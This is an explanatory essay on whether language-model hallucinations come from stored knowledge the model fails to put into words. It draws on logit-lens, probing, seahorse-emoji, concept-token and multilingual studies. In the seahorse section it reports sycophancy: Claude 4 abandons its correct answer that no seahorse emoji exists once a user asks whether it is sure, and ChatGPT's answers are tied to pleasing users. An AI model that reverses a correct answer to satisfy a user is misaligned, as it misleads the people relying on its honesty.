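# Do language model hallucinations reflect knowledge the model holds but cannot put into words?

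## The claim, and how a language model turns a hidden state into words

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the text. Some of these answers are fluent but false. Researchers call them hallucinations, and in most experiments the term means a wrong answer to a factual question.

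A language model may hallucinate because it lacks a fact and makes up something plausible, or because the right information exists somewhere inside the network but gets lost before it becomes text. A better-worded question or a better way of reading the network's internal states might recover lost information, but a missing fact has to come from outside, through a document, a search or more training.

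Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors, so that "I don't know" never counts as a hallucination.

Other researchers prefer "confabulation", a term from neurology. Some patients with brain damage give false accounts of their own past or present situation, filling a gap in memory with no intent to deceive. The word appeals to people who study language models because it describes filling a gap with something plausible, whereas "hallucination" suggests a false perception. Used this broadly, the term leaves open whether the model has stored the fact. Kim and colleagues define confabulation more narrowly, as a confident wrong answer that persists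 across every rewording, change of instruction and sampling setting they try. If some rewording does bring out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

### Three versions of the claim, and two rivals

The strongest form of the claim is that the model has encoded something for which no word exists, and confabulates because it has to print some word anyway. The usual example is the seahorse emoji, which models try to print although it does not exist. A missing vocabulary item is not enough to cause this, since a model can combine several items to spell or describe almost anything.

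A more modest version of the claim is that the right word exists and the model's internal states favour it to some degree, but another word scores higher at the last step. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ask in *On the Tip of the Tongue* whether the correct answer is absent from the computation or present but too weak at the end.

The failure could also come earlier, if the fact is stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but the question doesn't bring it into the computation. The title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) refers to both this possibility, the lost keys, and its main rival, the empty shelves, where the model never stored the fact.

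The simplest rival explanation is that the model has stored nothing relevant, typically because the fact was rare in the training text. Ruscio and Thompson cite studies in which accuracy depends strongly on how popular a person or place is. They also cite a theoretical argument that a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match real frequencies, must hallucinate at some rate on rare facts. The other rival explanation is that the model learned something false during training. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and a model that repeats one may be reproducing what it learned.

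Each of the five explanations could be true of different errors, so the question is what share of errors each one explains. Behaviour alone cannot answer this because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a fact that the model stores but cannot retrieve looks the same from outside as a fact it never stored.

### From a question to a word

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain how a language model processes a prompt using the example "New Orleans is in", which someone might enter to find out which US state the city is in. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

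The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" receives information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". A small neural network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Information never moves back to earlier tokens or lower layers. "Louisiana" does not appear in the prompt, so it can enter a hidden state only if the model's parameters supply it.

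One vector decides the next token: the hidden state at the last layer and the last position, usually written *h*. Whatever bears on the prediction must have reached *h* by then. The model compares *h* with the unembedding, a matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token *v*, its logit, is the dot product of *h* with that token's row:

logit(*v*) = *h* · *W*[*v*]

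To compute it, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A token therefore scores well when *h* points in the direction of its row, and a longer row magnifies the score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(*v*) = exp(logit(*v*)) / (sum of exp(logit(*w*)) over all tokens *w*)

A toy case with two numbers per vector and two tokens shows how the right answer, here "Louisiana", can get a lower probability than a wrong one. Let *h* be (2, 1), the row for "Louisiana" (1, 1) and the row for "Texas" (1.5, 0.5). The logits are 3 for "Louisiana" and 3.5 for "Texas", and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 38% and 62%. The final state still substantially supports the right answer. If the software always takes the most probable token, it prints "Texas" every time, but if it samples in proportion to the probabilities,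 it prints "Louisiana" in roughly four runs out of ten.

The model adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole computation again to produce the next one. Once it has added "Texas", it produces every later token from text that includes that word.

The versions of the claim correspond to different places on this route. If the parameters encode "Louisiana" but it never enters a hidden state, the model has failed to recall the fact. If "Louisiana" is detectable in the middle layers but *h* ends up closer to "Texas", the model has failed to select it. The no-word version requires an *h* that no token or sequence of tokens would express. If the parameters don't encode the fact at all, it can't be found at any layer.

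### Reading the layers in between

Every hidden state has the same length as *h*, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to an early layer and see which tokens score highest there. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In GPT-2, the lowest layers often gave nonsense, somewhat higher ones gave guesses of roughly the right kind, and the upper layers refined them. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to "autoregressive". The method works because each layer adds to the vector instead of rebuilding it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer, though not always. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and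 fixed the problem by training a separate translation for each layer. If the logit lens doesn't show an answer at some layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is absent.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Researchers run statements with known truth values through the model, record the hidden state for each, and train the classifier to separate true from false using only those states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. The classifier may learn to detect something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took truth probes that scored over 80% on common facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing, even after some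 training on other negated sentences. Researchers can also train a second probe on random labels, as Ruscio and Thompson did, to see how much of the score comes from the classifier's own flexibility.

### What it can mean to hold information

The claim that a model holds the answer "Louisiana" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The least demanding is that the answer is decodable, meaning that a lens or a probe can read it from a hidden state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that these tools mainly reveal what a state contains and leave open whether the model uses it.

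To show that the model uses the information, researchers must intervene on the hidden state. They change it along the direction thought to encode the information, or replace it with a state from another run, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues accept such a change as evidence of causal influence, but warn that an intervention can disturb several features at once or work through an unintended path.

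*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a newer lens, which finds for each token the direction that makes the model more likely to say it now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. The researchers extracted vectors for named concepts and split each into a "sayable" part along these directions and a remainder. The sayable part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one part of the item's vector for that of a different item. The new item entered the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the sayable part, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. Most of what the model represents about a concept thus has little direct effect on what it reports. Some content may therefore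 never reach words, but every concept in the test had a name, so the result does not show that the model represents anything unnameable.

A model can also hold an answer in the sense of ranking it above the alternatives. To test this, a researcher supplies a list of candidates that includes the right answer, "Louisiana", and checks whether it gets the best score. The score may come from output probabilities or from hidden states. Researchers call it hidden knowledge when hidden states rank the right answers better than any output-based score does.

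The most familiar sense of knowing is recall on request, which depends on how the request is worded. Kim and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting knowledge as accessible if any of 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings produces the right answer. Among questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly after some rewording, the median question got a right answer from only 17% of the paraphrases with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. These rates are low enough that some of the right answers could be lucky guesses.

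None of the four amounts to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. First, the representation should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right. Second, it should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and rewording a statement doesn't change its value. Third, the same decoding method should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Fourth, the model should use the representation to decide what to output. Accuracy alone is too weak a standard because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on almost any set of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein also see some evidence that the third standard is not met, because in one study the direction that separated true from false differed between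 positive and negative sentences about cities. They leave open whether any language model meets the standards. If a probe finds "Louisiana" when the model printed "Texas", it shows that "Louisiana" can be decoded from the model's internal state, which is a much weaker claim than that the model believed it.

### The tip-of-the-tongue analogy

Researchers who think the model holds the answer often compare it to a person with a word on the tip of the tongue. Brown and McNeill (1966) reported the first experiment on that state in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*. They read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "apse". Students who could not produce a word, but felt sure they knew it and were on the verge of recalling it, wrote down whatever came to mind. The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student later recognized the word or found the one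 they had been looking for, and 57% of the first-letter guesses in those cases were correct.

Later work has weakened that last finding. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, note that Brown and McNeill collected no guesses from students outside the tip-of-the-tongue state, so they had nothing to compare the 57% with. In a 2023 study that made the comparison, people in the state offered more guesses, but their guesses were no more likely to be right.

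*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares a language model that produces an encoded fact only after reasoning at length to a person who retrieves a name by thinking around it. The paper does not claim that the underlying processes are alike. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) based an experiment on this comparison, asking three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) to name 200 everyday objects from their descriptions. When a model failed to name an object but could pick out its description, information about the name in the hidden states was reduced but not absent. This result rests on 15 to 34 matched pairs of objects per model. Cárdenas Piepereit notes that the analogy is limited because a language model has no separate stage for the form of a word, and the study did not measure a feeling of knowing or test for partial access, such as knowing a first letter.

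Two other features of the tip-of-the-tongue state limit the analogy with hallucination. The word exists, and the person usually recognizes it on hearing it, so the analogy fits failures of recall or selection but doesn't support the idea that no word is available. The person also knows that something is missing, whereas a hallucinating model outputs a wrong answer and continues. One of the two psychologists, trying to remember the street name Cornish, came up with Congress, Corinth and Concord and knew that all three were wrong.

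## When no word exists for what the model represents

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue is searching for a word that exists, but the strongest form of the claim about hallucinations requires a case where no word or symbol exists, such as the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that lists the characters computers exchange as text, including emoji, has a tropical fish, an octopus and a horse, but it has never had a seahorse.

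### What the models answered

On September 6, 2025, a user on X posted an exchange in which ChatGPT 5 failed to recognize that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a website that tests other models on the same question, cites that post as its origin.

On SeahorseBench, Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, began one answer with "yes" and a unicorn, retracted the unicorn, and then offered and retracted a horse face and an octopus. It then correctly stated that no standalone seahorse emoji exists, but falsely added that a 2023 update had introduced one as a combination of characters. In an exchange that another user posted, GPT-5 went through a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp and a horse, gave a jellyfish as its final answer, and retracted that too. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made a different kind of error. It answered that the emoji exists and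 invented a code point (the number that identifies a character in Unicode) and a Unicode version for it.

Google's Gemini and Meta AI did better. Both identified the emoji as a false memory that many people share, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*.

### Vogel's explanation

The best-known explanation comes from Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who maintains an open-source library for steering language models. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (vgel.me, 2025), Vogel puts the question to GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then uses the logit lens to look for the cause. The lens needs access to hidden states, which the companies behind those models do not provide, so the internal evidence comes from an open model in Meta's Llama 3 family.

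The blogger Sebastian Spicker retells the result in a later essay, *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026). In the late layers, the hidden state came to represent something like "seahorse + emoji", which is a sensible state for a model about to print a seahorse emoji. But the unembedding had no matching entry and gave the highest score to some other emoji.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a more detailed account of this step by Brian Huang. To print an emoji, a model must produce a final state that resembles the unembedding's row or rows for that emoji. The right vector is roughly the direction for the animal plus a direction for "emoji", though in principle those rows could point anywhere. This kind of arithmetic became familiar from word2vec, an older method of representing words as vectors, in which adding and subtracting vectors often gave meaningful results.

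When a model combines "horse" with "emoji" in its middle layers, the resulting state comes out as the horse emoji. Combining "seahorse" with "emoji" produces an equally orderly vector, but there is no seahorse emoji, so no row of the unembedding matrix lies where the vector points. The unembedding still gives every token a score, and the software prints one of them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

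Suppose vectors have only three numbers, which stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". A model about to print a seahorse emoji produces the final state *h* = (2, 2, 3). The vocabulary has three tokens, and for simplicity, the written word "seahorse" is one of them.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Dot product with *h* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (0, 1.1, 1) | 5.2 | 47% |
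| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5.0 | 39% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 14% |

The horse emoji scores highest because it matches the state on two features and its row is slightly longer. The written word matches both animal features but scores lower because the state points strongly towards "emoji". There is nothing wrong with the state itself, because if the vocabulary had a seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1), its dot product would be 7 and it would get 74% of the probability.

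Now suppose someone asks the same toy model for a horse emoji, and the final state is (0, 2, 3). The horse emoji again scores 5.2, but the fish falls to 3 and the word to 2, so the horse gets 87%. Nothing in the scoring marks the first horse as a substitute, but it won with only 47%. Spicker's claim that a model prints a substitute with the same confidence as an exact match therefore need not hold. A flatter distribution could reveal that the model has no exact match to print, though whether it does in a real model has to be measured.

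### The loop of corrections

Once the software has added the horse emoji to the text, the model processes it as input. The text now has a horse where the preceding words call for a seahorse, so a correction is likely to come next. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a similar account by a writer named van der Meulen. In that account, the tokens "sea" and "horse" lead ChatGPT to emoji of sea life, often the tropical fish. A correction then becomes the most probable continuation, because people often write something and immediately correct it.

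This explains one correction, but not why the model keeps correcting itself. As Spicker points out, the model corrects itself using what it has learned about animals, in this case that a dolphin is not a seahorse. The correction leaves the original error in place, since the text still implies that a seahorse emoji exists. The model therefore tries again, and the rejected emoji now in the text steer it towards a different one. In some runs the model settles into a cycle, while in others it gives up or concedes that the emoji doesn't exist.

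Ordinary pretraining gives a model little chance to learn about this problem, because it predicts text that people wrote, which doesn't show what happens when one of the model's own states comes out as the wrong token. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards or penalizes the model's own answers, could teach it which attempts fail.

The loop resembles one part of the tip-of-the-tongue state. The psychologist trying to recall "Cornish" knew that "Congress" and "Corinth" were wrong, and the models usually recognize that their emoji are wrong. But they do so only after printing them, and the emoji they are trying to produce does not exist.

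### Is a missing token the cause?

Spicker concludes that a model that fails on the seahorse has its facts right and lacks only a way to output them, unlike a model that invents a citation, which has its facts wrong. Spicker calls the underlying error the "vocabulary completeness assumption", meaning that the model treats everything it has learned about as something it can print. On this view, more factual training would not help, and looking things up would help only if the model could also look up its own list of tokens.

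A missing token cannot have caused either model's error. Kimi K2 answered "yes", an ordinary token, before it printed any emoji. The code point that gpt-oss-20b invented consists of letters and digits, all of which the model can print. These models reproduced a false statement about Unicode, and the search for the emoji followed from it.

Many people also believe that a seahorse emoji exists, and an unembedding can't explain their mistake. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel. Models may have learned the error from people who believe it, or models and people may have reached it separately, because so many other sea animals have emoji that a seahorse seems bound to have one too. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

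The false statement therefore explains why the model says yes and tries to produce the emoji, while the missing emoji explains why it prints a horse or a fish instead. A model that had learned that there is no seahorse emoji could say so in ordinary words, as Gemini and Meta AI did in the heise online report. Contrary to Spicker's conclusion, better facts would prevent the failure, and so would a search of the Unicode list.

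Pressure to agree with the user may also contribute. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* connects ChatGPT's answers to its tendency to produce whatever will satisfy the user. In one exchange that a user posted, Claude 4 produced a unicorn and an octopus, then wrote that it didn't think a seahorse emoji existed. When the user asked whether it was sure, it wrote that there was one after all and offered a wave and a seal.

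Describing the seahorse emoji as a gap in the model's vocabulary is also misleading, because many tokenizers can fall back on bytes, the small units computers use to store text. This lets a model spell out an emoji that has no token of its own. Any model that had learned the byte sequence of a newly approved emoji could print it this way.

 The seahorse has no byte sequence. The gap is in Unicode, and everyone who writes on a computer shares it.

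### Why a missing token rarely blocks expression

Models use several tokens to express most of what they write. Kimi K2 had the word "seahorse" throughout its failed search and wrote it repeatedly. Spicker compares the model to a translator who meets a French word with no English equivalent. A careless translator writes the nearest English word, while a careful one says that no exact equivalent exists and explains the idea. This comparison weakens the strong claim, because the careful translator can explain the idea in ordinary English words.

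A model can also represent a concept that has no token of its own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* trained probes on Llama-2-7b to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state. At the last token of a name or a long word such as "intermittent", the individual tokens became harder to recover around layer 10. The researchers suggest that this "erasure" may occur because the model processes several tokens as one vocabulary item. If they are right, the model in effect has a larger vocabulary than its list of tokens, and it can treat "seahorse" as a unit even though it reads and writes the word as several tokens.

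Spicker's second example is the word "ununderstandable". Reddit users reported that models denied it was a word, defined it wrongly or used it awkwardly, though Spicker could not verify every report. The word follows the normal rules of English, and a model can easily spell it from smaller tokens. But the word hardly ever occurs in writing, so the model lacks experience with it.

A missing token matters more when the format prevents the model from combining other tokens to express the same thing. If a user demands a single emoji and the right one doesn't exist, the model has to print an approximation or break the instruction. Most factual questions don't have this limit, and their answers are names, dates and places that people have already put into words.

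More radically, a model might represent something that even a long description would fail to convey. The seahorse example is not evidence for this, because "seahorse emoji" describes the content exactly. The logit lens would be a poor tool for finding such a case, because it displays every state as a ranking of existing tokens. *interpreting GPT* warned from the start that hidden states probably contain information the lens misses.

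### Limits built into the unembedding

The unembedding does impose some mathematical limits on what a model can express in one step. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a final state of 1,600 numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently. Imagine a table with one row for each possible prompt and one column for each token, filled with the model's logits. This table is the product of two matrices:

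*L* = *H* · *W*ᵀ

Here *H* contains the final state for each prompt and *W* is the unembedding. The rank of *L*, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, cannot exceed 1,600. Real language may require more patterns than that. If so, the model cannot reproduce all the correct probabilities exactly, however good the rest of the network is. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

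The smallest possible example has one number per vector and three tokens, A, B and C, with the rows −1, 0 and 1. For a final state *h*, the logits are −*h*, 0 and *h*. C has the highest logit whenever *h* is positive, and A does whenever *h* is negative. All three tie when *h* is zero, so B can never have the highest logit on its own.

The same thing happens in larger models whenever a token's row is a weighted average of other rows. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so the token can never score highest, whatever the network computes. Its row lies inside the shape that the other rows enclose. In a random scatter, many points lie inside the shape when there are only one or two dimensions, but almost every point is a corner when there are thousands, so few tokens should have this problem. Very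 rare tokens are the most likely to have it, because training has done little to move their rows away from the rest.

The small example also shows how the bottleneck could produce an error. Suppose A and C are equally good continuations and B is wrong. The model can make A and C equally likely only by setting *h* to zero, which makes B just as likely. Sampling then produces B a third of the time, although nothing in the prompt supports it. A larger final state gives the model more ways to keep B's probability low, so the size of this effect in practice depends on the model and the words involved.

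Information can also be present in the final state and have almost no effect on the next token. The unembedding magnifies some directions in the state far more than others, and singular value decomposition finds these directions and the magnification of each. Content along a weakly magnified direction hardly changes any logit. A change that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the next token, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A probe could still detect content of either kind.

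These limits apply to a single step. If a token can never have the highest probability, the model can usually write the same word with smaller tokens. If some content doesn't affect the next token, it may still influence later tokens from the lower layers through attention. In the question about New Orleans, the model can output either "Louisiana" or "Texas", so the limits of the unembedding don't explain why it would choose the wrong one.

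### Adding a new word to a frozen model

If a missing word were a serious obstacle, giving the model a new one should help. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Each new word was a token with its own input embedding, the vector that represents the token in the model's input. They trained only these vectors and froze the rest of the model.

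To train a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they took ordinary questions and added a request for such an answer, using the new word instead of a description. They paired each question with one response that had the desired property and one that did not. Training then changed the word's vector until the frozen model favoured responses with the property. Each word had 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions.

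The words worked well on 100 new questions. Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each one moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to the level in the training examples (100%). The average over seven concepts was 92%. Words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" each reached 103%, and only the word for long answers did poorly, at 36%. For four of five more complicated concepts, such as a preoccupation with islands, the new words did about as well as the training examples or better.

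The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant. Although it had never seen definitions of them, it described the word for wrong answers as marking "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Because a plausible description could still be invented, they tested each one by substituting it for the new word in the prompt. If the model behaved the same way, the description had captured something that affected its behavior.

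These descriptions reached 83% on average, close to the words themselves, but Gemma did not produce them alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could also see how Gemma behaved while answering. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", where Gemma's answers may have been full of "like". Even with that help, the description reached only 32%, compared with 103% for the word. The vector controlled the behaviour, but the model could not explain it well. "Use the word *like* often" is a simple English instruction, so a shortage of words cannot have caused the failure.

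### The odd synonyms

Single-word synonyms did much worse than long descriptions. The first synonym that Gemma offered reached 25% on average, and the best reached 39%. Some synonyms looked wrong to a human reader but still had an effect. Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms".

The first one they found was "lack", which Gemma gave as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's responses, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

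Many of these synonyms may be left over from the start of training, rather than evidence of a meaning that models share and people don't. Training has to start from some vector, and the researchers used the one for "accurate" or "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for flattery started from "single" and produced "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". The word for frequent use of "like" also started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect. "Lack" doesn't fit this pattern, though a reader might also take "a lack answer" to mean an answer with something missing.

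One experiment came closer to a concept without a name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word, represented by a vector, for responses to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. People have no everyday word for this property and would struggle to recognize it. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. A trained vector can therefore convey a property that examples convey poorly. Still, one English sentence can define the property, even if a reader could not act on the definition.

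None of these experiments tested whether a model hallucinates because it lacks a word. Hewitt and colleagues let the model take the new words as input but did not allow it to print them. They also chose every concept themselves, rather than starting from something the model already represented without a name. They cite an earlier study that found superhuman chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, but AlphaZero is not a language model.

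### A token for hallucination

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, applied a similar method to hallucination itself. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then trained the token's embedding to predict the surrounding text while the rest of the model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, stayed frozen. The training text contained definitions of hallucination but no examples of good or bad answers.

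To test the token, they asked the model 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia articles. The model had to answer from memory, and only the instruction it received varied. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the responses as correct answers, hallucinations or abstentions, and its labels closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 100.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among attempted |
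|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of hallucination | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate [new token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Generate [new token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Do not generate "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with all the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

The token clearly carried some of the intended meaning. Forbidding it reduced hallucinations by 6.8 percentage points, and asking for it increased them by 2.5. But forbidding it also reduced correct answers by 7.5 points, because the model declined to answer far more often. Among the questions it attempted, the share of correct answers fell slightly, so the token made the model more cautious without making it better at identifying its wrong answers.

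The ordinary word "hallucinations" and the full set of definitions had much the same effect, so a new word for the concept was evidently unnecessary. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model is poor at predicting whether an answer will be right before giving it, and that any warning therefore makes it withhold right and wrong answers alike.

The new token and the full definitions had almost identical overall figures, but they often gave different results on the same question. When asked for the French pilot who flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*, the model correctly named Charles Nungesser with the definitions in the prompt, but named Antoine de Saint-Exupéry with the new token. When asked for the founding year of Virginia Commonwealth University, it gave the right answer, 1838, with the token and a wrong one, 1968, with the definitions. The definitions contained neither answer, and the software always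 took the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause the differences. The model could produce both correct answers, but whether it did depended on the wording of an instruction about something else.

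## When an answer known in one language is lost in another

Ottawa is the capital of Canada whatever language someone asks in, and both English and Chinese have a name for it. Asking the same question in different languages therefore tests the claim more directly than the seahorse emoji does, because only the words change. If a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese, it has encoded the fact, and the error must come from how it handles Chinese.

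In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B for Canada's capital in Chinese, and it wrote the Chinese name for Toronto. But when they applied the logit lens to the model's middle layers, they found the English word "Ottawa".

### From a Chinese question to a Chinese answer

Wang and colleagues explain such errors with a three-stage pipeline. The model maps the question into representations that many languages share, retrieves the answer there, and converts it into the requested language in the last layers. The model can fail to retrieve the answer, or it can retrieve the answer and then lose it during conversion.

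To find where each stage begins, they built KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and compared the model's hidden states for pairs of questions in different languages. The two questions in a pair were about the same fact, the same kind of fact for different subjects (such as the capitals of Canada and Spain), or different kinds of fact.

In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the hidden states for questions about different kinds of fact began to diverge around layer 9, which suggests that the model had identified what sort of answer was required. Hidden states for questions about different subjects diverged from about layer 12, as the model retrieved particular answers. Questions about the same fact in different languages had similar hidden states until about layer 28, after which the states diverged.

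On these averages, the Chinese question about Canada first produces a state that represents something like "capital". The state then favours the English word "Ottawa". It turns towards Chinese only in the last few layers, where the Chinese name for Toronto overtakes the Chinese name for Ottawa.

The middle layers favour English because of the training data. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training text, and English tokens dominated its middle layers whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM-560M, a smaller model with 31.3% English in its training text, the middle layers had a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other tokens.

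### How many errors happen at conversion

Wang and colleagues showed that wrong answers tend to overtake right ones in the last layers, but did not count how many errors follow this pattern. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted them in *Paths Not Taken*. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,385 prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, such as "The main religion in Thailand is", and it completed only 21.3% correctly.

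They classify 21.7% of the 1,877 errors as failures of conversion, because the logit lens put the right English answer first at layer 21. They classify the other 78.3%, where it did not, as failures of retrieval.

By the same test, the share of errors that are conversion failures varies by layer, from 12% at layer 20 to between 23% and 25% at layers 22 to 25 and 51% at layer 26. The test is also lenient, because it accepts any token that forms part of the English answer, so a short fragment could pass. About a quarter is a reasonable but rough estimate for this model.

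Some of the remaining errors involve facts that the model stored but did not retrieve, and others involve facts that it never stored. The model answered 61% of the test questions correctly in English and 20% in the other languages. If the questions covered the same facts, at least half of the non-English errors concerned facts that the model could produce in English. That is far more than the 22% in which the English answer ranked first at layer 21, so much of the loss seems to happen before the model has an answer to translate.

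Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, found a larger role for conversion when they asked two models to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Conversion failures caused more than half of the errors for 65% of the language pairs with Aya-23-8B and 78% with Llama-3.1-8B. The task requires no factual recall because the prompt contains the word to translate. Bafna and colleagues also accepted a correct intermediate answer in any language except the source language. Only 31% of these answers in Aya and 49% in Llama were in English, so a search for English answers alone, like the one by Lu and colleagues, could miss some conversion failures.

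Conversion failed most often in languages with little training text. These failures accounted for 91% of Llama's errors in translating from Spanish into Marathi. Of the multilingual evidence, this comes closest to showing a model that has an answer but no word for it, because the model may never have learned the Marathi word. But the word exists, and the model could still have given the answer in another language.

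### Repairing retrieval and conversion

If the model holds the answer, an intervention that adds no facts should be able to bring it out. Lu and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.2-3B translated single words much better when asked to translate them than when it had to convert its own answer into another language. They averaged its hidden states over translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference to the hidden state at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. With this "translation vector", the model converted 68% of its correct English answers into the right final answer, up from 40%. In Chinese, the share rose from zero to 67%.

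For retrieval, they averaged hidden states from prompts with five worked examples and added the average, a "recall vector," at layer 3. They used the same two vectors for every language and every kind of fact.

| Language of the question | No intervention | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
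| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

Across the five non-English languages, accuracy rose from 20% to 32% with the translation vector, 39% with the recall vector and 41% with both. With the recall vector, the right English answer also appeared inside the model for 52% of questions, up from 29%. The model had therefore stored many of the facts it failed to retrieve.

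The recall vector also improved accuracy in English by 11 points, so it fixes more than a language problem. The prompts are unfinished sentences that the model could continue in many ways, and the worked examples used to build the vector show that a short answer should come next. Some of the gain may come from this cue about format.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix conversion failures by bypassing the conversion step. For each language, they used questions the model had answered correctly to fit a linear map from a hidden state near the end of the network directly to a final state. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2-7B and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M. But English also improved, by 3.7 points in LLaMA2 and 11.4 in BLOOM, although an English answer in an English-centred model needs little or no conversion. The map must therefore also correct other late errors, so repaired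 conversion cannot account for the whole gain.

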